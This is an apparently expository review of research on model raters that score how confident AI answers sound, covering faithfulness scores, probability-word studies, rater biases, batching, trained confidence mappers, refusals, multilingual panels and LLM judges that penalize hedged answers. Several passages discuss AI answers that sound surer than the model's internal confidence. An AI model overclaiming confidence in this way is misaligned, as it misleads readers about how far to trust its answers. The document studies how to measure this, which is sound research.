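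The bias could make a faithfulness score too high or too low. Suppose an AI answers that it is possible that Tintoretto painted the Mona Lisa, and its internal confidence in this is 0.20. Suppose also that people hear a confidence of 0.45 in the sentence, whatever they know about art. The answer sounds surer than the AI is, and F should be 1 − |0.45 − 0.20| = 0.75. But the model rater classifies the answer as false and rates it lower. If its ratings of true and false answers differ by 0.50, centered on the human value, it gives the sentence 0.20, so the reported F is 1. If the AI had named Leonardo, with the same wording and internal confidence, the rater would have given 0.70 and F would have been 0.50.

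The rater misses all the overclaiming in the wrong answer, where it is most likely to mislead someone, and reports twice as much as there is in the right one. This example uses invented numbers and the expression with the largest gap. An average gap of 7 points would shift each score by only about 0.035.

Even a small gap can mislead a study of whether an AI sounds surer when it is right. If an AI says "probably" in every answer, its wording doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. But a biased rater would score the right answers a little higher, so the hedges would appear to carry information. The bias also follows what the rater believes rather than what is true. If the rater shares the AI's mistake, as it well might when a model rates its own answers, it will presumably score the wrong answer higher instead of lower.

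### Newer models and the word "possible"

The models in that study are now old. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, most of them much newer, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model 11 expressions, ten times each, and asked for a number from 0 (the event will definitely not happen) to 100 (it definitely will). They used the averages that Mosteller and Youtz collected in 1990 as the human standard.

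The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at 37. On the decisiveness scale that difference is 0.14, about the size of the rater error in the earlier worked example. However, the human average is an unreliable benchmark for this word, because some people read "possible" as near zero and others as near 50, and a model that answers 51 is close to the second group.

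Models also gave higher numbers than people to the other expressions between the fixed points, both positive and negative. The paper's abstract singles out negative expressions such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the evidence for this is weaker than the abstract implies. The extra inflation for negative words averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9, and was borderline significant (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.067 on another). It was not significant when the models had to explain their answers. The paper's analysis calls the asymmetry "suggestive rather than established", which seems right.

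The models' general inflation also appears in pairs of opposites. In the human averages, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 rather than 100, because "unlikely" is the stronger word. For models, they add up to about 96. "Probable" and "improbable" add up to 84 for people and 91 for models. Models thus treat the opposites as more symmetrical than people do, and a model rater will tend to understate how much doubt "unlikely" conveys to a reader.

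Asking models to explain their answers did not bring those answers closer to people's. It usually made a given model's answers more consistent with each other, but it could also introduce strange mistakes. In one trial, the explanation from GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, led it to answer 90% for "impossible". Given "almost certain", gpt-oss-20b estimated how likely anyone would be to type the text of the prompt and answered 1%. For "possible", several of the strongest models became less consistent when they explained their answers, perhaps because they interpreted the word differently each time.

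Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model is consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fits, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stands for. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 26 to 28 for four small models. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25, so the small models' results matter to anyone considering a small rater to save money. A low error is less informative than a high one, because a model can be consistent while using words in a way no reader does.

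The human averages are decades old, so some of the differences could reflect changes in how people use the words. Petridis and colleagues also used only one phrasing of each prompt. More importantly for model raters, they presented each expression alone, without a speaker or a claim. The models had no claim to judge true or false, so the study cannot show whether newer models still have the prior-knowledge bias.

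### Has anyone retested the bias?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison of true and false statements with newer models and a human panel. The nearest is *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), which tests a simpler skill. It gave ten downloadable models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. But the models answered yes less often when X was false, by 28 percentage points with "I believe" and by 50 with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they answered yes 14 points more often when X was false.

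The models often seem to have judged whether X is true instead of answering the question they were asked. Nguyen and Salim had another model classify samples of the models' written reasoning, and about 43% of the samples were mainly fact-checking. On false claims, the answers in those samples were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Adding an instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for the verbs "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Adding an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37%.

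These are yes-or-no answers about what a user has just said, with no human comparison, so they don't measure the size of the bias in confidence ratings. They make it plausible that the bias persists in some newer models and that the prompt can reduce it. Yona and colleagues already tell the rater in their prompt to go only by the answer. It is unclear whether that is enough, since even the explicit ban on fact-checking left about one answer in five wrong.

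When users said they were 0% to 80% confident, the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time on both true and false claims. When users said they were 100% confident, accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model. If confidence ratings behave the same way, a model would be least reliable at rating wrong answers that sound certain, such as flat, unhedged ones.

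The benchmark behind this test, introduced in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), also includes beliefs held by a third person, such as Mary or James, which are closer to "Sonia believes". A fairly direct retest would replace plain "believes" in those items with graded expressions and have a human panel judge the same sentences.

### Gendered and Chinese prompts

A rater might also assign a phrase a different value depending on the speaker or the language. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models with the 123 responses to the Illinois survey on 17 expressions, each placed in short contexts. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. The medians for GPT-4 and people were 15 points apart for "likely" and 10 for "probable" and "unlikely", but identical for "almost certain", "highly likely"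 and "about even". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a human reader assumes about 65%.

This result is compatible with the finding that GPT-4 agrees with a panel better than most individuals do, although it sounds less favorable to GPT-4. A significance test is designed to detect any systematic difference from the human answers. A model can differ on most expressions and still be closer to the human average than a typical person is, because typical people are far from it too.

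Each model gave statistically similar numbers for almost every expression whether the subject of the prompt was "he" or "she". The one exception was GPT-4 on "probably", where the difference was weak (p = 0.07) and the medians were the same. With ten responses per expression and gender, the comparison could miss a small effect. For both pronouns, the models' answers varied less than people's do, and for some expressions they were all the same. Kejriwal writes that changing "he" to "she" often made the estimates more rigid, which is a stronger claim than the 2024 comparisons between the two support.

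The prompt's language mattered more, at least for some expressions. When Tang and colleagues prompted in Chinese instead of English, the median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points for both GPT models, while the median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. One possible reason is that a common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", which would almost reverse the phrase's meaning. If so, the models may have interpreted the Chinese sentence correctly.

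ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, differed significantly from the human answers on 12 of the 17 expressions. But those answers all came from an English survey, and Chinese speakers might well differ from them too, so the study can't show whether ERNIE-4 matches Chinese speakers. A model that rates Chinese answers needs to be checked against a panel of Chinese speakers.

### From single words to whole answers

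Word tests take very little effort and are a good way to rule out a rater. A model that gives "unlikely" a higher number than "likely" in a plain sentence is very unlikely to do better with a paragraph. Passing is weaker evidence that a model can rate paragraphs well.

A rater can give a phrase a sensible value and still misread the sentence around it, as seems to have happened with "little chance" in the earlier example of the Peruvian novelist. Perhaps for this reason, Gani and colleagues checked their rater on both single hedges from the Illinois survey and longer texts that people had rated.

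The expressions in word tests are also rather unlike the hedges chatbots use. None of Belem and colleagues' 14 expressions is in the first person, whereas an AI tends to write phrases like "I'm not certain, but I believe". A test with only impersonal phrases would not show whether a rater responds to first-person hedges as the readers in Kim and colleagues' experiment did.

Real answers may also contain several hedges at once. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a table of human values for 115 phrases, based on an average of 336 ratings each. They score an answer by averaging the values of its hedges, and they cite older research in which listeners did roughly the same. Two hedges worth 0.70 therefore still come to 0.70, although a reader who took each as a separate reason for doubt might give the answer a lower value.

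The paper then used the human values to predict which of a model's own answers were right. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on grade-school arithmetic. A table can therefore accurately describe how readers understand probability words and still be a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

Duan and colleagues improved the predictions by fitting a new value for each phrase to the model's record of right and wrong answers. If answers marked "very likely" are right half the time, the fitted value moves toward 0.50, even though readers may take the phrase to mean 0.85. The fitted values are useful for catching errors, but they no longer measure perceived confidence. A study of faithful wording that used them as D would miss overclaiming.

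A model that gives a phrase the right number may still be unable to choose the right phrase. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested this choice with short stories. In one, a toy is hidden in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "has to" be in the third, and if it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the other two. On tests where guessing would be right half the time, four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 51 to 72% of the time, and four with 70 to 72 billion were right 80 to 95% of the time.

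A model should get both versions of a story right to count as understanding the difference. The weakest model got both right for 2.4% of the pairs, and the strongest for 90.7%. That skill matters for the AI that writes the answer, but the rater needs the reverse skill and has to apply it to whole sentences whose claims it may already treat as true or false.

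## Model ratings of whole answers compared with human ratings

A whole answer mixes hedges with facts, arguments and asides, and a rater has to rate all of it with one number. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings of two sets of longer texts to find out how closely a model's ratings follow people's.

The first set had 800 texts, in equal numbers from five sources: persuasive arguments by people and models, comments on a Canadian newspaper's website, posts from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, writing about scientific findings, and a small Llama model's arguments about political claims. Fourteen coders scored the texts for assertiveness from 0 to 10. On average, a single coder's scores correlated at 0.70 with the mean score. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further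 to reproduce these scores. On texts not used in training, its squared error was less than half that of earlier automatic measures.

Fine-tuning helped less with unfamiliar kinds of text. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on four of the sources and tested it on the fifth, its squared error averaged 1.08, compared with 1.26 with only a prompt. A fine-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters did best, at 0.87. These errors are on a standardized scale, which usually means the human scores had a variance of 1. If so, giving every text the average score would produce an error of 1, so the fine-tuned GPT-4o may have learned little that carries over to a new kind of text.

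### How pooling raises a correlation

For the second set, 467 people in the United States each rated the assertiveness of four explanations, for a total of 1,868 ratings. GPT-4 had written the original explanations to justify its verdicts on whether political claims were true. GPT-4o then rewrote each one twice at about the same length, with instructions to sound like a confident chief executive in one version and like someone discussing an unfamiliar topic in the other. The fine-tuned GPT-4o scored all three versions.

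| Explanations | Rank correlation between rater and people |
|---|---|
| All together | 0.593 |
| Less assertive rewrites | 0.048 |
| Originals | 0.400 |
| More assertive rewrites | 0.372 |

The overall correlation is higher than the correlation within any of the three groups because the groups differ so much from each other. A rater that can only distinguish the timid versions from the chief executive's versions will agree with people about most pairs of texts, even if it can't tell one timid text from another.

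An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Say that the three groups average 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for both people and the rater. Within each group, both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, but they are unrelated to each other. The correlation over all the texts is then

r = B / (B + W)

where B is the variance of the group averages (0.027) and W is the variance within a group (0.017). This gives r = 0.61, although the correlation within every group is zero. The real rater did better than that on the originals and the more assertive rewrites, so the contrast between versions doesn't account for all of the 0.593.

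The separate figures understate the rater's ability a little. Texts within a group sound more alike, so more of the variation in their average human ratings comes from which people happened to rate which text. The groups are also fairly small. The paper's p-values imply about 80 explanations in each, which gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.17 to 0.26 for the less assertive rewrites and 0.20 to 0.57 for the originals. The rater may have some ability to order the less assertive texts, but not much.

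The relevant figure depends on what a researcher wants to rate. The 0.593 applies to a study that compares heavily hedged answers with answers stated flatly. For answers that one AI writes in its ordinary style, 0.400 is a better guide, because the original answers were written without instructions to sound sure or unsure. The near-zero correlation among less assertive texts is a problem for research on excessive hedging, where the rater has to distinguish an answer with too many hedges from one with the right number.

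Some of Ghafouri and colleagues' example scores also look odd. A text that declares an "undeniable truth" about the environment and calls politicians who disagree "fundamentally misinformed" scores 0.42. Another, which lists reasons why the accuracy of a claim about hospital bills is hard to assess, scores 0.68. Most readers would probably score the first text higher. The second may score high because it is quite firm about the lack of evidence. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which also arises with refusals.

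### Short answers and long texts

Gani and colleagues compared ratings from two Google models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the cheaper Flash-Lite, with the fourteen coders' scores for 759 of the texts. They call these "long texts", although some are only a sentence or two. They also tested the models on 300 short factual answers with hedges. The models scored the texts either one at a time or in batches of 20.

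| Rater | Short answers, one at a time | Short answers, in batches | Long texts, one at a time | Long texts, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.599 | 0.494 |

These are Pearson correlations with the human values. In batches, Flash had a typical error (root mean squared error) of about 0.14 on the short answers and 0.19 on the long texts. Even the smaller error is close to the 0.15 that reversed the ranking of two models in the earlier worked example.

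People rated the long texts directly, but nobody rated the 300 short answers. Gani and colleagues inserted phrases from the University of Illinois survey into those answers and compared the model's score for each answer with the survey's value for its phrase. A program that only looked up the survey values would have a correlation of 1. Flash's correlation of 0.884 is therefore good evidence that it can find a familiar hedge in a sentence and give it about the right number, but not evidence about how the rest of an answer changes readers' impressions.

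The rater also seems to have been given some of the answers to the short test. Its prompt includes scored examples, four of which contain hedges from the survey: "little chance" (0.129), "we doubt" (0.224), "about even" (0.506) and "probably" (0.689). A list of 17 hedges elsewhere in the paper has the same four values, rounded to two decimal places, and the Illinois survey also covers 17 expressions. The paper doesn't name the source of the example scores, but they very likely come from the survey that the researchers used for validation.

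The prompt also ranks four pairs of hedges, such as "likely" above "probable", and all four rankings agree with the list. In total, the prompt gives a value or a rank for 12 of the 17 hedges. These hints may not have helped Flash much, since Petridis and colleagues found that models given no hints rank such phrases much as people do. A separate correlation for the five hedges missing from the prompt would show how much the hints helped.

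A leak matters less for the long texts. Several other examples in the prompt, including the angry comment about climate policy, seem to come from the coders' texts, but a handful among 759 can hardly change the correlation. Flash's correlation of 0.629 is not far below the 0.70 of a single human coder, which is slightly inflated because the coders' own scores were part of the mean. However, pooling different kinds of text may raise Flash's correlation here too, because newspaper comments tend to sound more assertive than sentences about scientific findings, and a rater could do fairly well just by telling them apart.

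After these checks, Gani and colleagues used Flash to rate a third kind of text, the individual steps of reasoning traces. One of their main results depends on these ratings. They found that models trained to reason at length sounded much less sure than ordinary versions of the same models, but were no less confident internally. On graduate-level science questions, the reasoning version of a Llama model had an average decisiveness of 0.46, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary version, while two measures of its internal confidence were slightly higher.

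Random rating errors mostly cancel out over so many steps, so they can't explain a drop of 0.34. A systematic error could explain part of it. Reasoning traces contain many remarks where the model questions or corrects itself, and Flash may rate these as doubt where a human reader would see only careful checking. Human ratings of even a few hundred steps would help settle this.

### Scoring texts in batches

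Flash's correlations barely changed when it scored texts in batches of 20 instead of one at a time, but Flash-Lite's changed a great deal. On short answers, Flash-Lite's correlation rose from 0.436 to 0.827 with batching, and its typical error fell from 0.33 to 0.17. On long texts, its correlation fell from 0.599 to 0.494.

A plausible explanation is that a weak model can compare hedges more easily than it can score one in isolation. Comparison is easier with twenty short answers that differ mainly in their hedges than with twenty unrelated arguments, which offer less to compare and more to keep track of. Gani and colleagues did not test this.

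If comparison is what helps, an answer's score depends partly on the other answers in its batch, which could bias a study of two AIs. An answer with "probably" might get a lower confidence score among flat assertions than among answers that express a lot of doubt, so the scores could change depending on whether the researcher mixes the AIs' answers or keeps them apart. Researchers can easily check for this by shuffling the answers into new batches and scoring them again.

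A model rater also needs to be validated in the format it will be used in. A researcher who tested Flash-Lite on single short answers would reject it, but one who tested it on batches of short answers might accept it and then use it on batches of long texts, where batching makes its ratings worse. Gani and colleagues planned to use Flash in batches of 20, so they validated it that way.

### Small models trained on human ratings

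A researcher can also train a small model to turn a sentence into a confidence score, instead of prompting a large one. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) call such a model a confidence mapper. Theirs is based on DistilRoBERTa, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it, with an added layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1.

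They trained one version without human ratings, using sentences that large language models had written to express five levels of confidence, with the intended level as the label (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1). They trained another on human ratings. For comparison, they gave OpenAI's models either the decisiveness prompt from Yona and colleagues or a direct request for a score from 0 to 100 based only on the sentence's tone.

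| Rater | Mean squared error | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, decisiveness prompt | 385 | 20 |
| GPT-5, decisiveness prompt | 278 | 17 |
| GPT-5 mini, direct request | 192 | 14 |
| GPT-5, direct request | 183 | 14 |
| Small model trained on intended levels | 85 | 9 |
| Small model trained on human ratings | 51 | 7 |

The prompt mattered more than the model, since GPT-5 mini with the direct request did better than GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt. Both small models did much better than either, and they are also far faster and cheaper. With the decisiveness prompt, GPT-5 took almost 11 minutes and cost $3.12 to score the answers to one set of test questions, while a small model took 1.3 seconds on a local machine at almost no cost.

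Training doesn't always work this well. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared three methods of predicting human ratings on 560 answers in seven languages. The most accurate was a simple lookup that finds the most similar answers people have already rated and averages their ratings. Its average error was 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.152 for a small text-reading model similar to DistilRoBERTa and 0.183 for a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

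Terranova and colleagues suggest that the lookup performed best because hedges have a limited vocabulary and 560 answers are too few to train a larger model. The answers also suit a lookup unusually well. They give only the letter of a multiple-choice option, as in "I guess d.", so almost every word is part of the hedge. With longer answers, the lookup might average the ratings of answers that share a topic rather than a level of confidence. The study also didn't test a strong prompted model, so it is unclear whether the lookup would beat one.

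### Human ratings after filtering

The trained models' advantage over GPT-5 depends on the human ratings in the test, which Tao and colleagues filtered heavily. They started with 10,000 answers that GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for five levels of confidence, from "high" to "completely uncertain". Each answer had five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rate how confident it sounded, for a total of 50,000 ratings. Every worker also rated a few answers that experts had already rated, and the researchers rejected all the ratings of any worker who differed too much from the experts.

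Even so, many workers ignored an instruction to give refusals a score of 0. The researchers therefore identified workers who followed it consistently, and used their ratings to calculate a mean and standard deviation for each level. They discarded every rating that was more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. The final test contains the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings.

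If the ratings had followed a bell curve with those means and standard deviations, about 68% would have been kept instead of 26%. Many workers were probably careless, which is a good reason to filter. But the rule removes sincere, unusual readings along with careless ones. It also compares each rating with the level that the language model writing the answer was meant to express, so it favors workers who agree with that model.

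This filtering can change the average as well as the spread. For example, an answer might be written to express moderate confidence, for which the filter keeps ratings between 53 and 77. If five careful readers rate it 20, 40, 60, 65 and 70, their average is 51, but the filter drops 20 and 40, and the recorded human value becomes 65. A rater that returns the readers' true average would then have an error of 14 points, which is GPT-5's typical error with the direct request. A rater that recognizes the intended level and returns the usual value for it would have no error. If all five readers had rated the answer below 53, the filter would have removed it from the test.

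The results fit this concern. The small model trained only on the intended levels, with no human ratings, easily beat GPT-5. The version trained on human ratings learned from answers with fewer than three surviving ratings, which had apparently gone through the same filter. Unlike GPT-5, both versions could learn the test's assumptions.

Some of the advantage is probably real, because training on ratings also teaches a model how a particular panel uses the scale. One of the paper's example answers states without hedging that a first meeting happened in South Carolina. Its five ratings average 78, and a prompted model has no obvious reason to choose 78 over 95 or 100. However, the test contains few answers like this, with only 64 of the 1,622 at the "high" level and 988 at the "moderate" level. A rater could therefore be quite wrong about unhedged answers, which most AIs write by default,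 and still have a small average error.

Tao and colleagues themselves say that an average is a poor summary of such ratings, since both 30% and 70% could be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". Terranova and colleagues kept more of the disagreement. They asked each person for the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer. They excluded the six of 70 people who failed attention checks and kept every rating from the other 64. For about 11% of the answers, the ranges did not all connect, usually because one person disagreed with everyone else.

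In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three small language models rate each answer three times, and treated the spread of the nine scores as the disagreement among human readers. They checked these raters against the benchmark of Tao and colleagues. Because the filter had removed most of the human disagreement from that benchmark, the check is little help in judging whether the spread is realistic.

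The spread of the ratings has a large effect on their results because their main measure penalizes confident-sounding wrong answers more when the raters agree closely. These answers had an average penalty of 2.93 when agreement was high and 0.49 when it was low, although the high-agreement answers also sounded somewhat surer. If three similar models agree more than people would, the penalties will be too large.

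Yeh and colleagues also used the same three models to score how confident each hedge in a list sounds. A search then picks the hedges whose scores best match a target confidence, another model rewrites the answer with them, and the three models score the result. The researchers report improvements of up to 66% based on the models' ratings, but human readers might see less improvement.

Another limitation of both the English benchmark and the one in seven languages is that they contain almost no false statements, because the models that wrote the answers had the correct answer in their instructions and expressed it with varying confidence. A rater with a strong prior-knowledge bias, which rates statements as less confident when it judges them false, could therefore do very well on these benchmarks. Adding wrong answers with the same hedges would be an easy way to test for the bias.

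### Refusals

Tao and colleagues told workers to give a 0 to replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't definitively answer that", but the decisiveness prompt they tested against those workers gives refusals the maximum score of 1.0. Gani and colleagues' decisiveness prompt does too.

A few refusals can noticeably change a test result. Only 11 of the 1,622 answers in the test are at the level that includes refusals. If GPT-5 followed the decisiveness prompt and gave all 11 a score of 100, while the human values were close to 0, each would have a squared error of about 10,000. Together they would add about 68 to the mean squared error (110,000 divided by 1,622). GPT-5's error was 95 higher with the decisiveness prompt than with the direct request, so most of that difference could come from these 11 answers. In that case, the decisiveness prompt is not much worse than the direct request at scoring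 hedges.

Both definitions make some sense. An AI can be completely sure that it doesn't know something, and "I don't know" contains no claim that could be overconfident. But a reader who asks who produced a film and gets a refusal has no answer to be confident in. The choice matters a lot for faithfulness, which compares how sure an answer sounds with how sure the AI is. If an AI refuses a question every time, its replies agree perfectly, so its internal confidence, when measured by agreement, is 1. Its refusals are then perfectly faithful if they get a decisiveness score of 1, and completely unfaithful if they get a score of 0.

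Some replies are also hard to classify. One example from Tao and colleagues, "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance," gives no answer, but its five ratings range from 25 to 45. The raters may not have considered it a refusal, or may have followed their own impression instead of the instruction.

It is better to separate refusals from answers before scoring, and to report how many there are. A model can do most of this sorting. Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether explanations asserted that a claim was true, asserted that it was false, or did neither. It agreed with human labels 86.7% of the time on a sample of 100 explanations. Under either definition, a misclassified refusal could produce an error close to the full length of the scale, so it is worth checking the replies labeled as refusals by hand, since there are usually few of them.

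### Ratings in seven languages

The study by Terranova and colleagues also compares human ratings across languages. GPT-5 mini wrote answers in each language at four levels of confidence. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest probabilities that the AI seemed to assign to each of 80 answers.

| Language | People | Average lowest probability | Average highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
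| Japanese | 9 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| German | 10 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| French | 10 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| English | 10 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Hindi | 7 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 8 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Italian | 10 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The middle of the range is 0.58 for Italian and 0.47 for Japanese. The languages differed most at the two ends of the scale. At the lowest level of confidence, Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings than speakers of the other five languages. At the highest level, Japanese speakers gave the lowest ratings. The paper's text says more generally that Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings to low-certainty answers, but at the second-lowest level, English and German speakers gave higher ratings than both groups.

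Terranova and colleagues think these results confirm cultural and linguistic differences. That may be right, but the design allows other explanations. Each language had its own answers, so GPT-5 mini may have written less doubtful sentences in Italian at the lowest level. The researchers checked samples by hand only in English and Italian, and relied on translation back into English and on another model for the rest. Each panel had at most ten people, who rated all 80 answers in their language. A few generous raters could raise the results for a whole language, and the statistical tests compare answers without allowing for this.

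Disagreement within a language is easier to interpret, because everyone rated the same sentences. In Japanese, the ranges for a quarter of the answers split into separate clusters, compared with about 14% in English and 1% in Chinese. Several of the Japanese answers contained two hedges. One such answer means "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some people rated these answers close to zero, while others considered them only moderately unsure. A rater that averages the values of an answer's hedges, as Duan and colleagues do, would give ratings closer to the second group's.

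Whether the differences come from readers or from sentences, a model rater with an error of 0.03 in English may not have a similar error in Italian or Japanese. Even though the lookup could use human ratings from every language, its average error ranged from 0.063 in Hindi to 0.086 in Italian.

### What the panels were asked

People answered a different question in each of these studies. Ghafouri and colleagues asked how assertive an explanation was. Tao and colleagues asked how confident an answer sounded, based only on word choice and tone. Terranova and colleagues asked how likely the AI seemed to think it was that its answer was correct. This last question is the closest to perceived confidence as used in faithfulness scores, because people rate the AI's belief on a probability scale.

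The difference matters most for long texts, which have more room for a forceful tone. Flash's result was 0.884 on short answers and 0.629 on long texts. Part of that gap may therefore come from the concept being rated rather than the length, because the short answers were compared with survey probabilities and the long texts with ratings of assertiveness. Asking people the question about the AI's belief for the same long texts would separate the two explanations.

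None of these studies compares model and human ratings of how honest an answer seems. Terranova and colleagues came closest, collecting ratings of fluency and readability and, outside English, responses to a questionnaire on attitudes toward AI, but they did not ask about honesty. A good correlation between model and human ratings of confidence doesn't show that they would agree about honesty. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges clearly lowered people's confidence in the answers but hardly changed how trustworthy they thought the system was. A model that rates honesty by how sure an answer sounds would probably have predicted a drop in both.

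## Model judges that mark down hedged answers

Researchers also use language models as judges (LLM judges) to decide whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. This task differs from rating how confident an answer sounds. If the question is only whether Carl Bessai produced *No Clue*, "I believe it was Carl Bessai" and "It was Carl Bessai" should get the same verdict. To test LLM judges, researchers therefore add a hedge to an answer without changing its content and check whether the verdict changes.

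If a model judge marks answers down for hedging, we can't tell from its scores how much doubt it perceives in them. It could perceive the same doubt as people do but count it as a fault where people would ignore it.

### The EMBER benchmark

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMBER, an early test of this kind with 2,000 question-answering items and 823 instruction-following items. The question-answering items are factual questions with answers from GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which people had marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o added a common weakener, such as "I'm not entirely sure", or a common strengthener, such as "I am confident", and the researchers checked the edited answers. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the chatbot's answer, and decided whether that answer was correct.

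The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's answers.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, strengthener | Right answers, weakener | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, weakener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
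| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

When answers contained weakeners, Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right ones. It also accepted far fewer wrong ones, so the weakeners mainly made it stricter. Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are more robust, but the results fit that pattern only loosely. GPT-4o's acceptance of right answers fell by 19 points and Llama-3-70B's by only 3, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of them. Much stronger models have since replaced all five judges, so these figures are mostly of historical interest.

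Some of the weakeners may also have changed what the answers meant. "Seems unlikely", which makes up 6.7% of them, can turn a right answer into a denial, and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" sounds like the start of a refusal. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and corrected about 2% of its answers by hand, but a judge may have been right to reject some of the others. Still, "seems unlikely" is too rare to explain a 47-point fall.

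Lee and colleagues tried warning the judge that the markers "may be deceiving" and having it reason step by step. Both remedies helped, but neither removed the problem.

### People judging the same answers

Lee and colleagues then gave 100 of the question-answering items to nine people. Three judged the plain versions, three the versions with strengtheners, and three the versions with weakeners. Like the models, they saw the reference answer.

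People were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with weakeners. Each figure covers 300 judgments, so the difference is a single judgment (262 right against 261). Agreement within the groups, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.786 for plain answers, 0.739 with strengtheners and 0.676 with weakeners. The lowest agreement was on the hedged answers, but with three people per group this could be chance.

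Lee and colleagues have too little data to establish their conclusion that people have no bias against epistemic markers. Even if all the judgments were independent, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Each group also saw only one version, so three unusually lenient people in the weakener group could have hidden a small penalty.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a penalty for hedging. About 85% of EMBER's answers are right, but if weakeners had made people reject six more right answers and six more wrong ones, their accuracy would not have changed. Such changes also cancel out for some of the models. Over all 2,000 items, weakeners lower accuracy by about 26 points for Llama-3-8B and 10 for GPT-4o, but only 1 for Llama-3-70B, and they leave GPT-4-turbo's almost unchanged. The human results therefore differ clearly from Llama-3-8B's and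 probably from GPT-4o's, but they don't show that people differ from the other two models.

The reference answer matters too, because it reduces the task to checking whether two answers match. Without one, people do seem to penalize hedging. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write some responses in a cautious, uncertain tone and others in an authoritative one. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the authoritative responses. They also reported more errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers' own careful checks found fewer errors in the cautious responses.

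Marking down hedged answers can be reasonable when the truth is unknown. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people read messages from a worker placing puzzle pieces, who was right only 36% of the time. They rated the chance that the worker was right at 67% when the messages were detailed and at 56% when they were hedged. They also accepted fewer wrong moves when the messages were hedged (36% against 57%). Marking down the hedged messages therefore brought people closer to the truth. A judge that has the reference answer doesn't need to do this, because it can check whether an answer is right.

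### A penalty that mostly disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, set out to extend EMBER's finding to other languages. They ran a small pilot with 80 items made from five questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It accepted 19 of the 20 correct answers stated assertively (95%) but only 12 of the 20 correct answers that were hedged (60%), which looks like a large penalty.

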